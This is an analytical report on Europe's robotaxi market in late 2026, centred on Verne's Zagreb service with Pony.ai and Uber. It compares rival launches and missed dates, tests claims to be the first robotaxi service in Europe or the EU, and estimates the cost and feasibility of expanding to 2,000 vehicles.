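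The law firm Osborne Clarke advises companies affected by the EU assessment to map their dependence on suppliers and review their contracts. Verne's contract with Pony.ai is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Verne has the right to inspect updates, restrict access to data or keep the cars running if the partnership ends.

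## Other robotaxi services in Europe and the claim to be first

In December 2026, European cities that wanted robotaxis without Chinese technology had few working examples. London appears to have been the only European city outside Russia, besides Zagreb, where the public could pay for a robotaxi ride. The British startup Wayve supplies the driving system there, and Uber takes the bookings. Every London car has a safety operator, as does every paid ride in Zagreb.

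Zagreb probably had the European Union's first paid robotaxi service and, later, its first driverless robotaxi rides with passengers. The partners claim both as European firsts, but Moscow had a paid robotaxi in 2023, and a shuttle in Toulouse was carrying passengers without an attendant in 2021.

### The competitors in March and December 2026

| City and operator | Car | Driving system | March 2026 | Early December 2026 | Promised start | Actual start |
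|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb: Verne, with Uber | Arcfox Alpha T5 | Pony.ai Gen-7 | Road tests | Paid, open to the public, safety operator; driverless tests for invited passengers | 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
| London: Wayve and Uber | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Wayve AI Driver | No public rides | Paid, open to Uber customers, safety operator | Spring 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| London: Waymo, with Moove | Jaguar I-Pace | Waymo Driver | Test cars in the city | Tests with a safety operator, no public rides | September 2026 | None |
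| Munich: Waymo | Not known | Waymo Driver | Not announced | Preparations, no public rides | 2027 | None |
| Munich: Uber and Momenta | Not known | Momenta | Tests planned | No public rides reported | Tests in 2026 | None reported |
| Oslo: Ruter and Holo, with MOIA | Volkswagen ID. Buzz | Mobileye Drive | Six vans on order | No driverless service reported | Vans from summer 2026 | Not confirmed |
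| Furttal, near Zurich: Swiss Transit Lab | Nissan Ariya | WeRide | Tests | No driverless public rides reported | First half of 2026 | None reported |
| Madrid: WeRide, Uber and AVOMO | WeRide GXR | WeRide | No national permit | Permit for tests, no paid rides reported | End of 2026 | None reported |
| Eastern Switzerland: PostBus | Apollo RT6 | Baidu | Preparing for tests | Tests with a safety operator, no passengers | 2027 | None |
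| Madrid: Bolt | Lucid | Nvidia Alpamayo | Software not chosen | Planned | 2027 | None |
| Tesla: no European city | Tesla | Tesla | No service | No service reported | No firm date known | None |

Wayve's London service is the closest equivalent to Zagreb's. It opened almost five months later with fewer than 20 cars, according to Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026). Customers who request an ordinary Uber may get a robotaxi at no extra cost, and they can switch to another car before the robotaxi arrives (Uber, 2026). The service is approved for a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles, according to the London Assembly's transport committee.

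Madrid has the most competitors with a planned start date. TrustList's *Three robotaxi start dates for Madrid, and why 2027 is crowded* lists Waymo and Bolt for 2027, and the Chinese developer WeRide, with Uber and the fleet company AVOMO, for the end of 2026. The WeRide group already has Spain's first national permit for Level 4 passenger vehicles. Bolt announced only in October that it would use Nvidia's software, starting with Lucid electric cars.

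Baidu's most advanced European project is in rural Switzerland. PostBus, Swiss Post's bus company, began tests with safety operators in an 80-square-kilometre area on 1 June and plans to carry passengers from 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post’s self-driving taxis to carry passengers from 2027*. The fleet could grow to 25 cars, each carrying up to three passengers, according to the industry association SAAM. Baidu and Lyft had also planned to start in Germany and Britain in 2026, but no public service appears to have opened.

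Little is known about Momenta's project in Munich. Uber and Momenta said in 2025 that they would begin tests there in 2026. Tesla runs robotaxis in the United States, where Newsday (2026) described it as catching up with Waymo, but it does not appear to have a robotaxi service in Europe. The driver-assistance software Tesla sells to car owners is a different product because the owner has to supervise it.

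### How the approaches differ

**Waymo** comes closest to doing everything itself. It develops the driving system and plans to take London bookings in its own app, while a company called Moove looks after the cars (Waymo, 2025). This gives Waymo control over the whole ride and means it does not have to share the fare with a platform, but it has to find its own customers in every new city. In Nashville, however, its robotaxis are available through Lyft, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*.

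Waymo also has far more driverless experience than any other company in London. By September it had completed more than 20 million trips, and that month it started service in four more American cities. Waymo reports that its cars have 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance. Its arrival in Europe after Pony.ai is therefore very weak evidence of how well its cars drive.

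Wayve's software learns to drive from experience, without traditional high-definition maps or hand-written rules, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's *Uber and Wayve launch UK’s first autonomous rides in London* (2026). Pony.ai has also moved towards learned driving, but its Zagreb cars still need a detailed map. If Wayve's method works, it could enter new cities with much less preparation.

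The London service already uses this. Business Travel News Europe's *Uber and Wayve launch autonomous rides in London* reports that the cars can take passengers anywhere in the city, except on trips from the airports. Greater London covers about 1,570 square kilometres, roughly 15 times Verne's operating area. But every car has a safety operator, so the service does not show that Wayve could drive the whole area unsupervised. A mapped system in a small area is probably easier to make driverless, because engineers can test every junction.

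**MOIA**, Volkswagen's mobility company, works mainly with public transport authorities. Its partners include Ruter in Oslo, BVG in Berlin and Hochbahn in Hamburg, according to MOIA. It provides the vans and the booking software, and passengers going in similar directions share a vehicle. A transport authority can subsidise such a service where fares alone would not pay for it, for example in a suburb with few buses. However, this model makes decisions slower and depends on public budgets. MOIA could not easily bring it to Zagreb, because Croatia's licence for driverless taxis does not allow strangers who book separately to share a car.

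The three-company arrangement in Zagreb is the quickest to set up because each company brings something it already has. WeRide, Uber and AVOMO divide the work in much the same way in Madrid, which TrustList describes as the fourth of 15 cities in a plan by WeRide and Uber. But no single company controls the result. Verne has to negotiate with a supplier that has other customers, while Waymo can decide by itself to delay a launch or change its software.

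### Waymo's missed date in London

Waymo announced in October 2025 that it intended to offer rides in London in 2026 "with no human behind the wheel". In January it was aiming for the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London by fourth quarter* (2026). The engineering institution IET reported that the service could start as early as September. Popa describes a timetable with a passenger pilot in April and a commercial service in September.

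Waymo missed both of those dates. It began autonomous tests in London on 14 April, but always with a safety operator, according to FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride*, a machine-written forecast that cites news reports and official documents.

A driverless service in London needs three approvals:

- The Vehicle Certification Agency has to list the vehicle as safe to drive itself in London.
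- The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has to issue a permit for the passenger service.
- Transport for London (TfL) has to consent, within six weeks of a formal request.

No company had completed any of these steps by late August. FutureSearch reports that on 21 October TfL said it had still not received a request for consent. If TfL used the full six weeks, it would not decide on even an early December request until January. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, now gives 2027 as the planned launch year.

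As of early December, Waymo had not yet missed its fourth-quarter target, but it was almost certain to. FutureSearch considers early 2028 the most plausible time for a first paid driverless ride, though that estimate depends on guesses about when the agencies will act.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay is Waymo's fault. The British government did not open permit applications until May, a month after Waymo had planned to begin its pilot. In July, TfL's director of strategy said TfL was not "in a rush" to publish its guidelines. Waymo should have expected some delay, because its timetable depended on a permit scheme that did not yet exist.

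Waymo's recent problems in the United States are unlikely to help it in London. In November, California banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways after some had entered closed lanes and construction zones. Waymo stopped using highways in all its American markets and recalled the software in more than 4,400 vehicles, according to Walford. London's streets are different, but they have many roadworks, and British officials now have an example of Waymo cars misreading roadworks.

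### Other missed dates

Wayve and Uber were late too. A Greater London Authority paper gave spring 2026 as the expected start of a pilot of self-driving Ubers. The service that opened in September had a licensed driver in every car, and the companies gave no date for removing the drivers.

WeRide's project in the Furttal valley has slipped by at least several months. In November 2025, WeRide announced a Swiss permit for driverless operation and expected to carry the public without safety operators in the first half of 2026. SATW's *Between a breakthrough and key security issues* now puts this at the end of the year. WeRide and Uber are also aiming to start a separate service in Greater Zurich in late 2026, if the Federal Office of Transport agrees, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *WeRide and Uber set sights on bringing Robotaxi services to Zurich* (2026). Reportedly, neither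 that service nor the one in Madrid had begun by early December.

In December 2025, ARY News' *Germany's VW to roll out self-driving electric minibus in Oslo* repeated Volkswagen's goal of getting approval for driverless operation in Europe and the United States by the end of 2026. MOIA's announcement of the Oslo project gives 2027 as the target for EU type approval. The target may have been delayed, or the 2026 date may have referred to national permits.

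Verne's postponement of public driverless rides to 2027 is therefore normal for the industry. Its paid service is more unusual because it started in 2026, as planned.

### Was the paid service the first?

Pony.ai called the April launch "Europe's first commercial robotaxi service" but did not define "Europe". The most serious counterexample is in Moscow. The Russian technology company Yandex opened a robotaxi service in the Yasenevo neighbourhood on 7 June 2023 and charged 100 roubles (then about $1.23) a ride, according to TASS's *Yandex launches trial of AI-controlled robo-taxi in Moscow neighborhood*. The service ran from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m. for users aged 18 and over, with a test driver in the car.

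Almost three years after Yandex, Verne opened a very similar service. Yandex called its service a trial, but Verne also began with a small group of users from a waiting list, so the difference between a "trial" and a "commercial service" is partly marketing. By January 2026, Yandex's cars had reached central Moscow, and the company planned to have 100 in the capital, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's Robotic Taxis Begin Rides in Central Moscow* (2026).

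The claim is false if "Europe" has its ordinary geographical meaning, which includes Moscow. Yandex (2018) had already described its service in the Russian university town of Innopolis as the first in Europe to offer autonomous ride-hailing. About 100 people could order rides there through a chatbot, but the company's announcement is unclear about whether they paid.

Norway is a more difficult case. From January 2023, people in the Groruddalen area of Oslo could use an app to request shared rides in self-driving cars with safety operators, according to Mobileye, which supplied the driving system. A later EU-backed service with five cars began there in February 2025, according to Willmer (2025) in *Self-driving vehicles*. It is unclear from either account whether Ruter charged for these rides. If it did, Oslo had something close to a paid robotaxi before Zagreb, though Verne could answer that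 the cars were more like small buses because passengers shared them and used fixed pick-up points.

Norway is not in the EU, and no earlier paid robotaxi service within the EU is known. The claim to be first is therefore safest when limited to paid services in the EU.

The claim to be first also depends on what counts as a "robotaxi". In the Belgian city of Leuven, two self-driving WeRide shuttles began carrying passengers on 22 January 2026, eleven weeks before Verne's launch. They run as bus line 16 between the railway station and the suburb of Heverlee, and passengers buy tickets by app or text message, according to POLIS, a network of European cities. Leuven therefore had a ticketed self-driving service before Zagreb, but passengers could not choose where it went.

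### Were the driverless rides the first?

The September announcement called the start of "fully driverless Robotaxi test rides with passengers on public roads" a European first. The claim depends on each part of that wording, because several buses had already carried, or may have carried, passengers on public roads without a driver.

In November 2021 the French government authorised a small EasyMile shuttle to run without an attendant on a medical campus in Toulouse, France. Euronews (2021) called it Europe's first vehicle authorised to operate fully autonomously on a public road. ITS International confirmed that it ran without a supervisor on board, on a 600-metre route shared with cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians. EasyMile said anyone could use it on weekdays during set hours.

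Zagreb therefore did not have Europe's first driverless passenger rides on a public road. The shuttle was a much smaller technical achievement, however, because repeating the same 600 metres between a car park and a hospital entrance involves far fewer situations than driving to an airport at up to 80 km/h.

The city of Tampere, Finland, announced in *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026) that it planned to remove the safety operator from a self-driving bus on line 301 on 24 June 2026, eleven weeks before the Zagreb tests. The bus carries up to 12 people at low speed, connects with a tram line and requires an ordinary ticket. If the change happened on schedule, Tampere was selling driverless rides to the public before Zagreb offered free ones to guests. The article appeared nine days before the planned date, so it is good evidence of permission and preparation but weaker evidence that the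 bus ran as planned.

In April 2026, the Norwegian road authority approved a scheduled bus in Stavanger to run without a supervisor, according to IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026). Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* says the approval covers only selected sections of the route. Drones' *Autonomous public transportation* says passengers have ridden without a supervisor since April, but Sustainable Bus reported that the manufacturer, Karsan, was aiming to remove the supervisor in the third quarter. The later date is more plausible because it comes from the company that had to make the change.

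In February 2025, WeRide (2025) announced the "first European fully driverless commercial deployment" of its small bus in Valence, France. A month later, *France issues WeRide with Level 4 driverless permit* (James, 2025) reported that driverless operation was planned for July, so WeRide had announced the driverless deployment before removing the safety operator.

Permits can be misleading in the same way. WeRide's Swiss permit from November 2025 was for a robotaxi, so it came closer to Zagreb's claim than any bus did. But when the Zagreb service began, the Furttal cars were not yet carrying passengers without a safety operator. *Belgium issues first Level 4 test permit for WeRide Robobus public trials* (Awan, 2025) reports a Level 4 permit for the Leuven shuttles, but Belgian law requires a driver on board for every journey, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *De Lijn*.

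Russia remains uncertain. The report on www1.ru describes a stage of testing in which Yandex's cars drive fully autonomously in certain areas, but does not say whether they carry passengers. Limiting the September claim to the EU avoids this problem too.

| Wording | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's first paid robotaxi service for the public | Yes, as far as is known | No earlier example has come to light |
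| Europe's first paid robotaxi service | No, if Europe includes Russia | Moscow, June 2023 |
| The EU's first ticketed self-driving passenger service | No | Leuven, January 2026 |
| Europe's first paid driverless robotaxi service | No | Paid rides in Zagreb have safety operators |
| The EU's first driverless robotaxi rides with passengers | Yes, as far as is known | Earlier driverless vehicles were shuttles and buses |
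| Europe's first driverless passenger rides on a public road | No | Toulouse, November 2021 |
| The EU's first driverless robotaxi service open to the public | No | Only invited passengers could take the test rides |

The companies' wording in September was fairly careful, since it included "test rides" and "invited passengers". Headlines dropped those words. Alvarez's begins "First driverless robotaxi in Europe", which a reader could easily take to mean a service. Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. It appeared more than four months after paid rides began in Zagreb, which is in the EU, so the headline makes sense only if a robotaxi with a safety operator does not count.

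### Why Zagreb moved before larger cities

Zagreb has fewer than a million people, and most well-known European projects were in larger and richer places. Four explanations are plausible, but they do not account for both dates equally well.

**Early legislation** is the most obvious factor and probably the most overrated. Croatia has allowed driverless taxis in principle since about the end of 2024, after Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021 and Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Verne's paid rides also probably run under ordinary taxi law, so they may not have needed the new rules.

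The law matters more for September. Croatia let Pony.ai and Verne carry guests in tests without a safety operator. As of October 2025, Britain had not let even its own developers, Wayve and Oxa, test on public roads without safety drivers or remote supervision, according to Fortune (2025). Britain does not expect to implement its Automated Vehicles Act fully until the second half of 2027.

Verne, a local company, probably helped with both dates. It had spent years talking to the city's regulators, and its ties to Rimac made this easier, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026). Verne also had a strong reason to start in Zagreb because it had been promising to do so since 2021, whereas London was one of many possible markets for Waymo.

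London's authorities were less welcoming. *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported that in April the government was preparing a fast permit scheme while TfL warned that no existing self-driving vehicle met its licensing standards. On 1 October the London Assembly urged TfL to withhold consent unless companies met strict criteria. A month later Mayor Sadiq Khan asked for the power to limit the number of robotaxis. Zagreb's proposed rules contain no such limit.

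**EU money** is harder to assess. The grant was for a different vehicle, though the advance may have helped keep Verne going while it hired staff and built relations with officials. But public money does not reliably produce an early launch. The Furttal project is late, even though the canton of Zurich is paying 3.8 million Swiss francs towards it and Aargau 1.9 million, according to Swissinfo.

The small, supervised start best explains why the service could launch in April. The authorities had to accept relatively little risk because there were only nine cars, each with a trained operator on board. Verne could begin charging passengers before it had proved that Gen-7 was safe without an operator, and before the city had written its rules for driverless cars.

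Wayve took the same approach in London, but could start only after TfL granted private hire licences for its cars in August. A supervised start therefore allows an early launch but does not guarantee one, and Verne's good relations with the authorities may explain much of the five-month difference. Waymo chose to wait for permission to run driverless rides. It could perhaps have carried paying passengers in London by September if it had put licensed drivers in its cars, as Wayve did.

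## Plans for other European cities

Pony.ai and Uber plan to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe, about 200 times as many as Zagreb had in May 2026. Verne is separately discussing permits with 11 cities and preparing to operate in Berlin. None of the three companies appears to have announced a binding order for cars to use outside Zagreb, or a date for paid rides anywhere else in Europe.

### The 2,000-vehicle agreement

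On 14 August 2026, Pony.ai and Uber announced "plans to collaborate on the deployment" of more than 2,000 robotaxis in Zagreb and four other European cities in their joint release, *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026). They did not name the four cities or give a timetable, as Nordqvist pointed out in *Pony.ai and Uber plan more than 2,000 robotaxis across five European cities* (2026). They also mentioned the Middle East, but gave no details.

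In the announcement, which it filed with the American financial regulator, Pony.ai classed its plans as "forward-looking" statements and accepted no general duty to update them. The figure of 2,000 is therefore a target rather than a public commitment by Pony.ai or Uber.

When the Zagreb service became available in Uber's app a few days later, the partners said they would name the next locations by the end of the year, The Next Web reported. In October, Pony.ai announced projects with Uber in London and Manchester. These are probably two of the four cities, which would leave two unnamed.

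The August agreement gives Verne no clear role outside Zagreb. Pony.ai and Uber mentioned Verne only as the owner and operator of the Zagreb fleet, and wrote that "established local fleet partners selected for each market" may run the cars elsewhere.

Verne's position looked stronger in March, when the three companies said in a Business Wire release that Verne would obtain European regulatory approval for the partnership's launches and coordinate Pony.ai's cars in both apps. Verne may still become the local partner in some of the new cities, but its only publicly known share of the 2,000 cars is the Zagreb fleet, which it plans to expand to 30.

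### Verne's 11 cities

When the Zagreb service opened in April, Verne said it had begun permit discussions with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East and was considering more than 30 others, according to Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026).

Verne had used the same numbers two years earlier, but in stronger terms. Domus reported that in June 2024 Verne had "secured agreements" with 11 cities and was negotiating with more than 30. It planned to start in all 11 in 2027, according to TechInsights' *Rimac Previews Verne Ride-Sharing Service*.

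A city can sign a cooperation agreement long before it considers a permit, so permit discussions may be a step forward. The 2024 agreements concerned the two-seater with Mobileye's system, so Verne would have to redo much of the approval work for an Arcfox with Gen-7, even in a city that had welcomed the original plan. The number of cities has not grown in two years, and Verne has not announced a launch date for any of them.

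The Next Web (2026) named Britain and Germany as Verne's priority markets after Croatia. In October, Verne told Mrazović that tests were already taking place in some of the other European cities where it wanted to offer driverless rides. It did not name the cities, and it may have meant Pony.ai's tests. Pejković said the company's next funding round would pay for the expansion, so Verne probably does not yet have all the money it needs for it.

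### Pony.ai's other projects

Pony.ai announced on 8 October that it would start testing Gen-7 cars in London within weeks. Browning reported in *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve* (2026) that the company had earlier declined to give a firm launch date. James Peng had said there were "many moving parts".

Manchester followed about a week later. Cars with safety drivers were mapping the streets without passengers, and the companies had not announced a launch date, according to Browning's *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* (2026). Sia's *Pony.ai launches Gen-7 Robotaxi testing in Manchester* (2026) also reported the start of the tests, citing a post by Pony.ai.

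In Luxembourg, Pony.ai works with Uber's rival Bolt and the carmaker Stellantis. They announced a pilot in June to adapt the vehicles to local traffic and prepare for driverless operation, as 刘 (2026) reported in *小马智行Robotaxi将于伦敦启动道路测试，计划在欧洲五城部署超2000辆*. Any cars there are unlikely to count towards the 2,000 because Bolt is the platform.

| Plan | Companies | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cars in Zagreb in 2027 | Verne | Stated target |
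| More than 2,000 cars in Europe | Pony.ai and Uber | Stated target without a date |
| Manchester | Pony.ai and Uber | Mapping and tests |
| London | Pony.ai and Uber | Tests announced for autumn 2026 |
| Luxembourg | Pony.ai, Bolt and Stellantis | Pilot |
| Berlin | Verne | Preparations |
| 11 cities, unnamed | Verne | Permit discussions |
| More than 30 other cities | Verne | Under consideration |

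A signed order that named a buyer, a number of cars and delivery dates would be much firmer than anything in the table. The partners may have secret contracts of this kind, but they would have an obvious reason to advertise a large one.

### What a new city needs

A robotaxi company needs approval for its car, the streets it uses and its passenger service, often from different authorities. It can reuse much of its technical evidence when it applies in another country.

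In Zagreb, mapping, validation and the other preparations took about five months before the first paid rides. Several teams could prepare different cities at the same time, so five months per city would not by itself prevent a quick expansion.

The cars need somewhere to park, charge and have their sensors cleaned. Ten cars could share an ordinary company car park, but several hundred need a large site with a strong grid connection, which can take a long time to get.

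Each country can set its own rules for the remote operators who supervise robotaxis. Croatia's rules would stop Verne from supervising the Zagreb cars from Berlin, and Verne could supervise German cars from Zagreb only if Germany allowed it.

Pony.ai and Uber wrote that different partners may pay for and own the cars in each market. The Next Web's *Pony.ai and Uber to put more than 2,000 Chinese robotaxis* calls this an "asset-light" approach that avoids much of the cost. The approach works only if they can find a buyer for the cars in each market.

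At Pony.ai's target price in China, about €29,000 per car, 2,000 cars would cost €58 million. If they all went to EU cities and were charged the highest import duty, the total would be about €84 million. Cars adapted for Europe would probably cost more. A large leasing company could still afford them if it expected them to make money.

### Berlin as an example

*Robotaxi-Dienst Verne bereitet Start in Berlin vor* (2026) reports that Verne confirmed to the trade site electrive in November 2026 that it was building an operational presence in Germany. The report also mentions two job advertisements. The confirmation and the advertisements are better evidence of a real plan than a place on a list of 11 unnamed cities. But hiring a few people costs little compared with buying a fleet, and Verne does not appear to have announced a permit, fleet size or starting date for Berlin.

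Berlin's transport senator, Ute Bonde, wants driverless cars in the city as soon as possible, according to Express' *Jetzt kommt der „Gamechanger“*. Verne would have competition, however, because Waymo has also held talks with the city's administration, as Herger (2026) noted in *Waymo Prepares For Berlin*.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, and an ordinance from 2022 sets out the procedure. For a paid driverless service, Verne and its suppliers would need to complete these steps:

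1. **Approval of the car.** The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating permit. It has to show that the car can follow traffic rules without a driver and stop safely if it reaches the limits of its abilities. EU type approval could take the place of this permit.
2. **Approval of the operating area.** The car's owner applies to the authority responsible under state law. Berlin is a state as well as a city, so its own administration can approve most streets.
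3. **Registration.** The owner registers each car for use on public roads.
4. **Technical supervision.** The owner provides a qualified person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. This is close to the remote operator's job in Zagreb. The owner must also inspect and maintain the cars regularly.
5. **A passenger licence.** The operator needs permission under the Passenger Transport Act, which covers taxis, private hire cars and shared on-demand services.

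The first step could be the hardest for Verne because BAIC or Pony.ai would probably have to apply. Verne can negotiate with officials, but it did not develop Gen-7 and cannot prove on its own that the system is safe.

The passenger licence could also create a practical problem. In Germany, a private hire car must generally return to its base after a ride unless it has received another booking. If officials applied this rule to robotaxis, a small fleet with few customers would drive many kilometres without passengers.

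Verne could start sooner with a test permit from the KBA, but the law then requires a technical supervisor on site, which in practice has usually meant in the car. Cars with this permit may also be driven on the road only for testing, so Verne might not be able to charge fares from the start, which it did in Zagreb.

Other German projects have begun cautiously. In Munich, selected Uber customers can now ride in a robotaxi that uses Momenta's technology and has a safety operator on board, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Robotaxis* (2026). Berlin's public transport company, BVG, is testing self-driving Volkswagen vans in the north-west of the city. Its *Autonomous shuttles for Berlin* describes the project as preparation for a citywide service that could eventually have a five-digit number of vehicles.

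The table shows estimates of what Verne would need for a Berlin fleet of 100 cars. The estimates are based on the same 14 hours of daily service as in Zagreb and a 40-hour working week.

| Need | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | €29,000 each, plus up to €13,000 in duty | €2.9–4.2 million |
| Charging | 50 kWh per car, spread over ten hours at night | 500 kW on average |
| Safety operators | One in every car | 245 full-time jobs |
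| Remote operators, if driverless | One for every ten cars | About 25 full-time jobs |

Germany's minimum wage rises to €14.60 an hour in January 2027. At that rate, the safety operators' wages would total about €7.5 million a year, before the employer's social contributions. That is more than Verne would spend on the cars, even with the highest duty.

### From ten cars to 2,000

The companies do not appear to have published a fleet size for Zagreb since May, when it had about ten cars. With ten cars as the starting point, the constant monthly growth rate *g* needed to reach 2,000 cars in *m* months is:

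*g* = (2,000 / 10)^(1/*m*) − 1

| 2,000 cars by the end of | Monthly growth needed | Cars per month, if added at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 55% | 166 |
| 2028 | 25% | 83 |
| 2030 | 12% | 41 |

Verne's plan for Zagreb is much slower. If the fleet grows from 10 cars to 30 by the end of 2027 and then triples every year, it will reach 2,000 in late 2031. If Verne adds 20 cars every year, reaching 2,000 will take about a century.

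Neither pace is a good forecast for the whole partnership. The companies have reason to keep fleets small while the cars carry safety operators and to expand quickly afterwards. Other fleet owners can also buy cars at the same time as Verne.

Pony.ai can also obtain cars quickly. It had 1,975 robotaxis worldwide at the end of June, according to 刘, and 2,768 three months later. At that rate, it would add 2,000 in less than eight months. They will not all go to Europe, because most of its business is in China and it is expanding elsewhere too. According to Global Times' *Chinese driverless technology firm to deploy over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026), the company wants to operate in more than 20 cities worldwide by the end of 2026. But the supply of cars is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

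The EU's annual limit of 1,500 vehicles is not the main obstacle either, partly because cars in London and Manchester would not count towards it.

Demand is a more serious concern. At 23 rides per car per day, as in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, 2,000 cars would need 46,000 rides a day, while the whole Zagreb service averaged about 27 rides a day. Larger cities could provide much of the missing demand. Browning reports that people make nearly six million journeys a day in Greater Manchester. At the same rate per car, 500 robotaxis would need only about 0.2% of those journeys.

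The main limit on expansion is probably the need for permission to run the cars without safety operators. With an operator in every car, a fleet of 2,000 would need about 4,900 full-time staff to provide 14 hours of service a day. At the €12 an hour assumed for Zagreb, they would cost about €123 million a year, roughly twice the cost of buying the cars at Pony.ai's target price.

Higher fares in London might cover those wages, but Uber would still have little reason to replace many human drivers with such cars, and investors would have little reason to buy the cars.

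The authorities will grant permission only if they trust the driving system, so the constraint is partly technical. Verne still does not have permission after eight months of paid rides in Zagreb. Pony.ai and Uber will need it in several cities before a fleet of 2,000 vehicles makes commercial sense.
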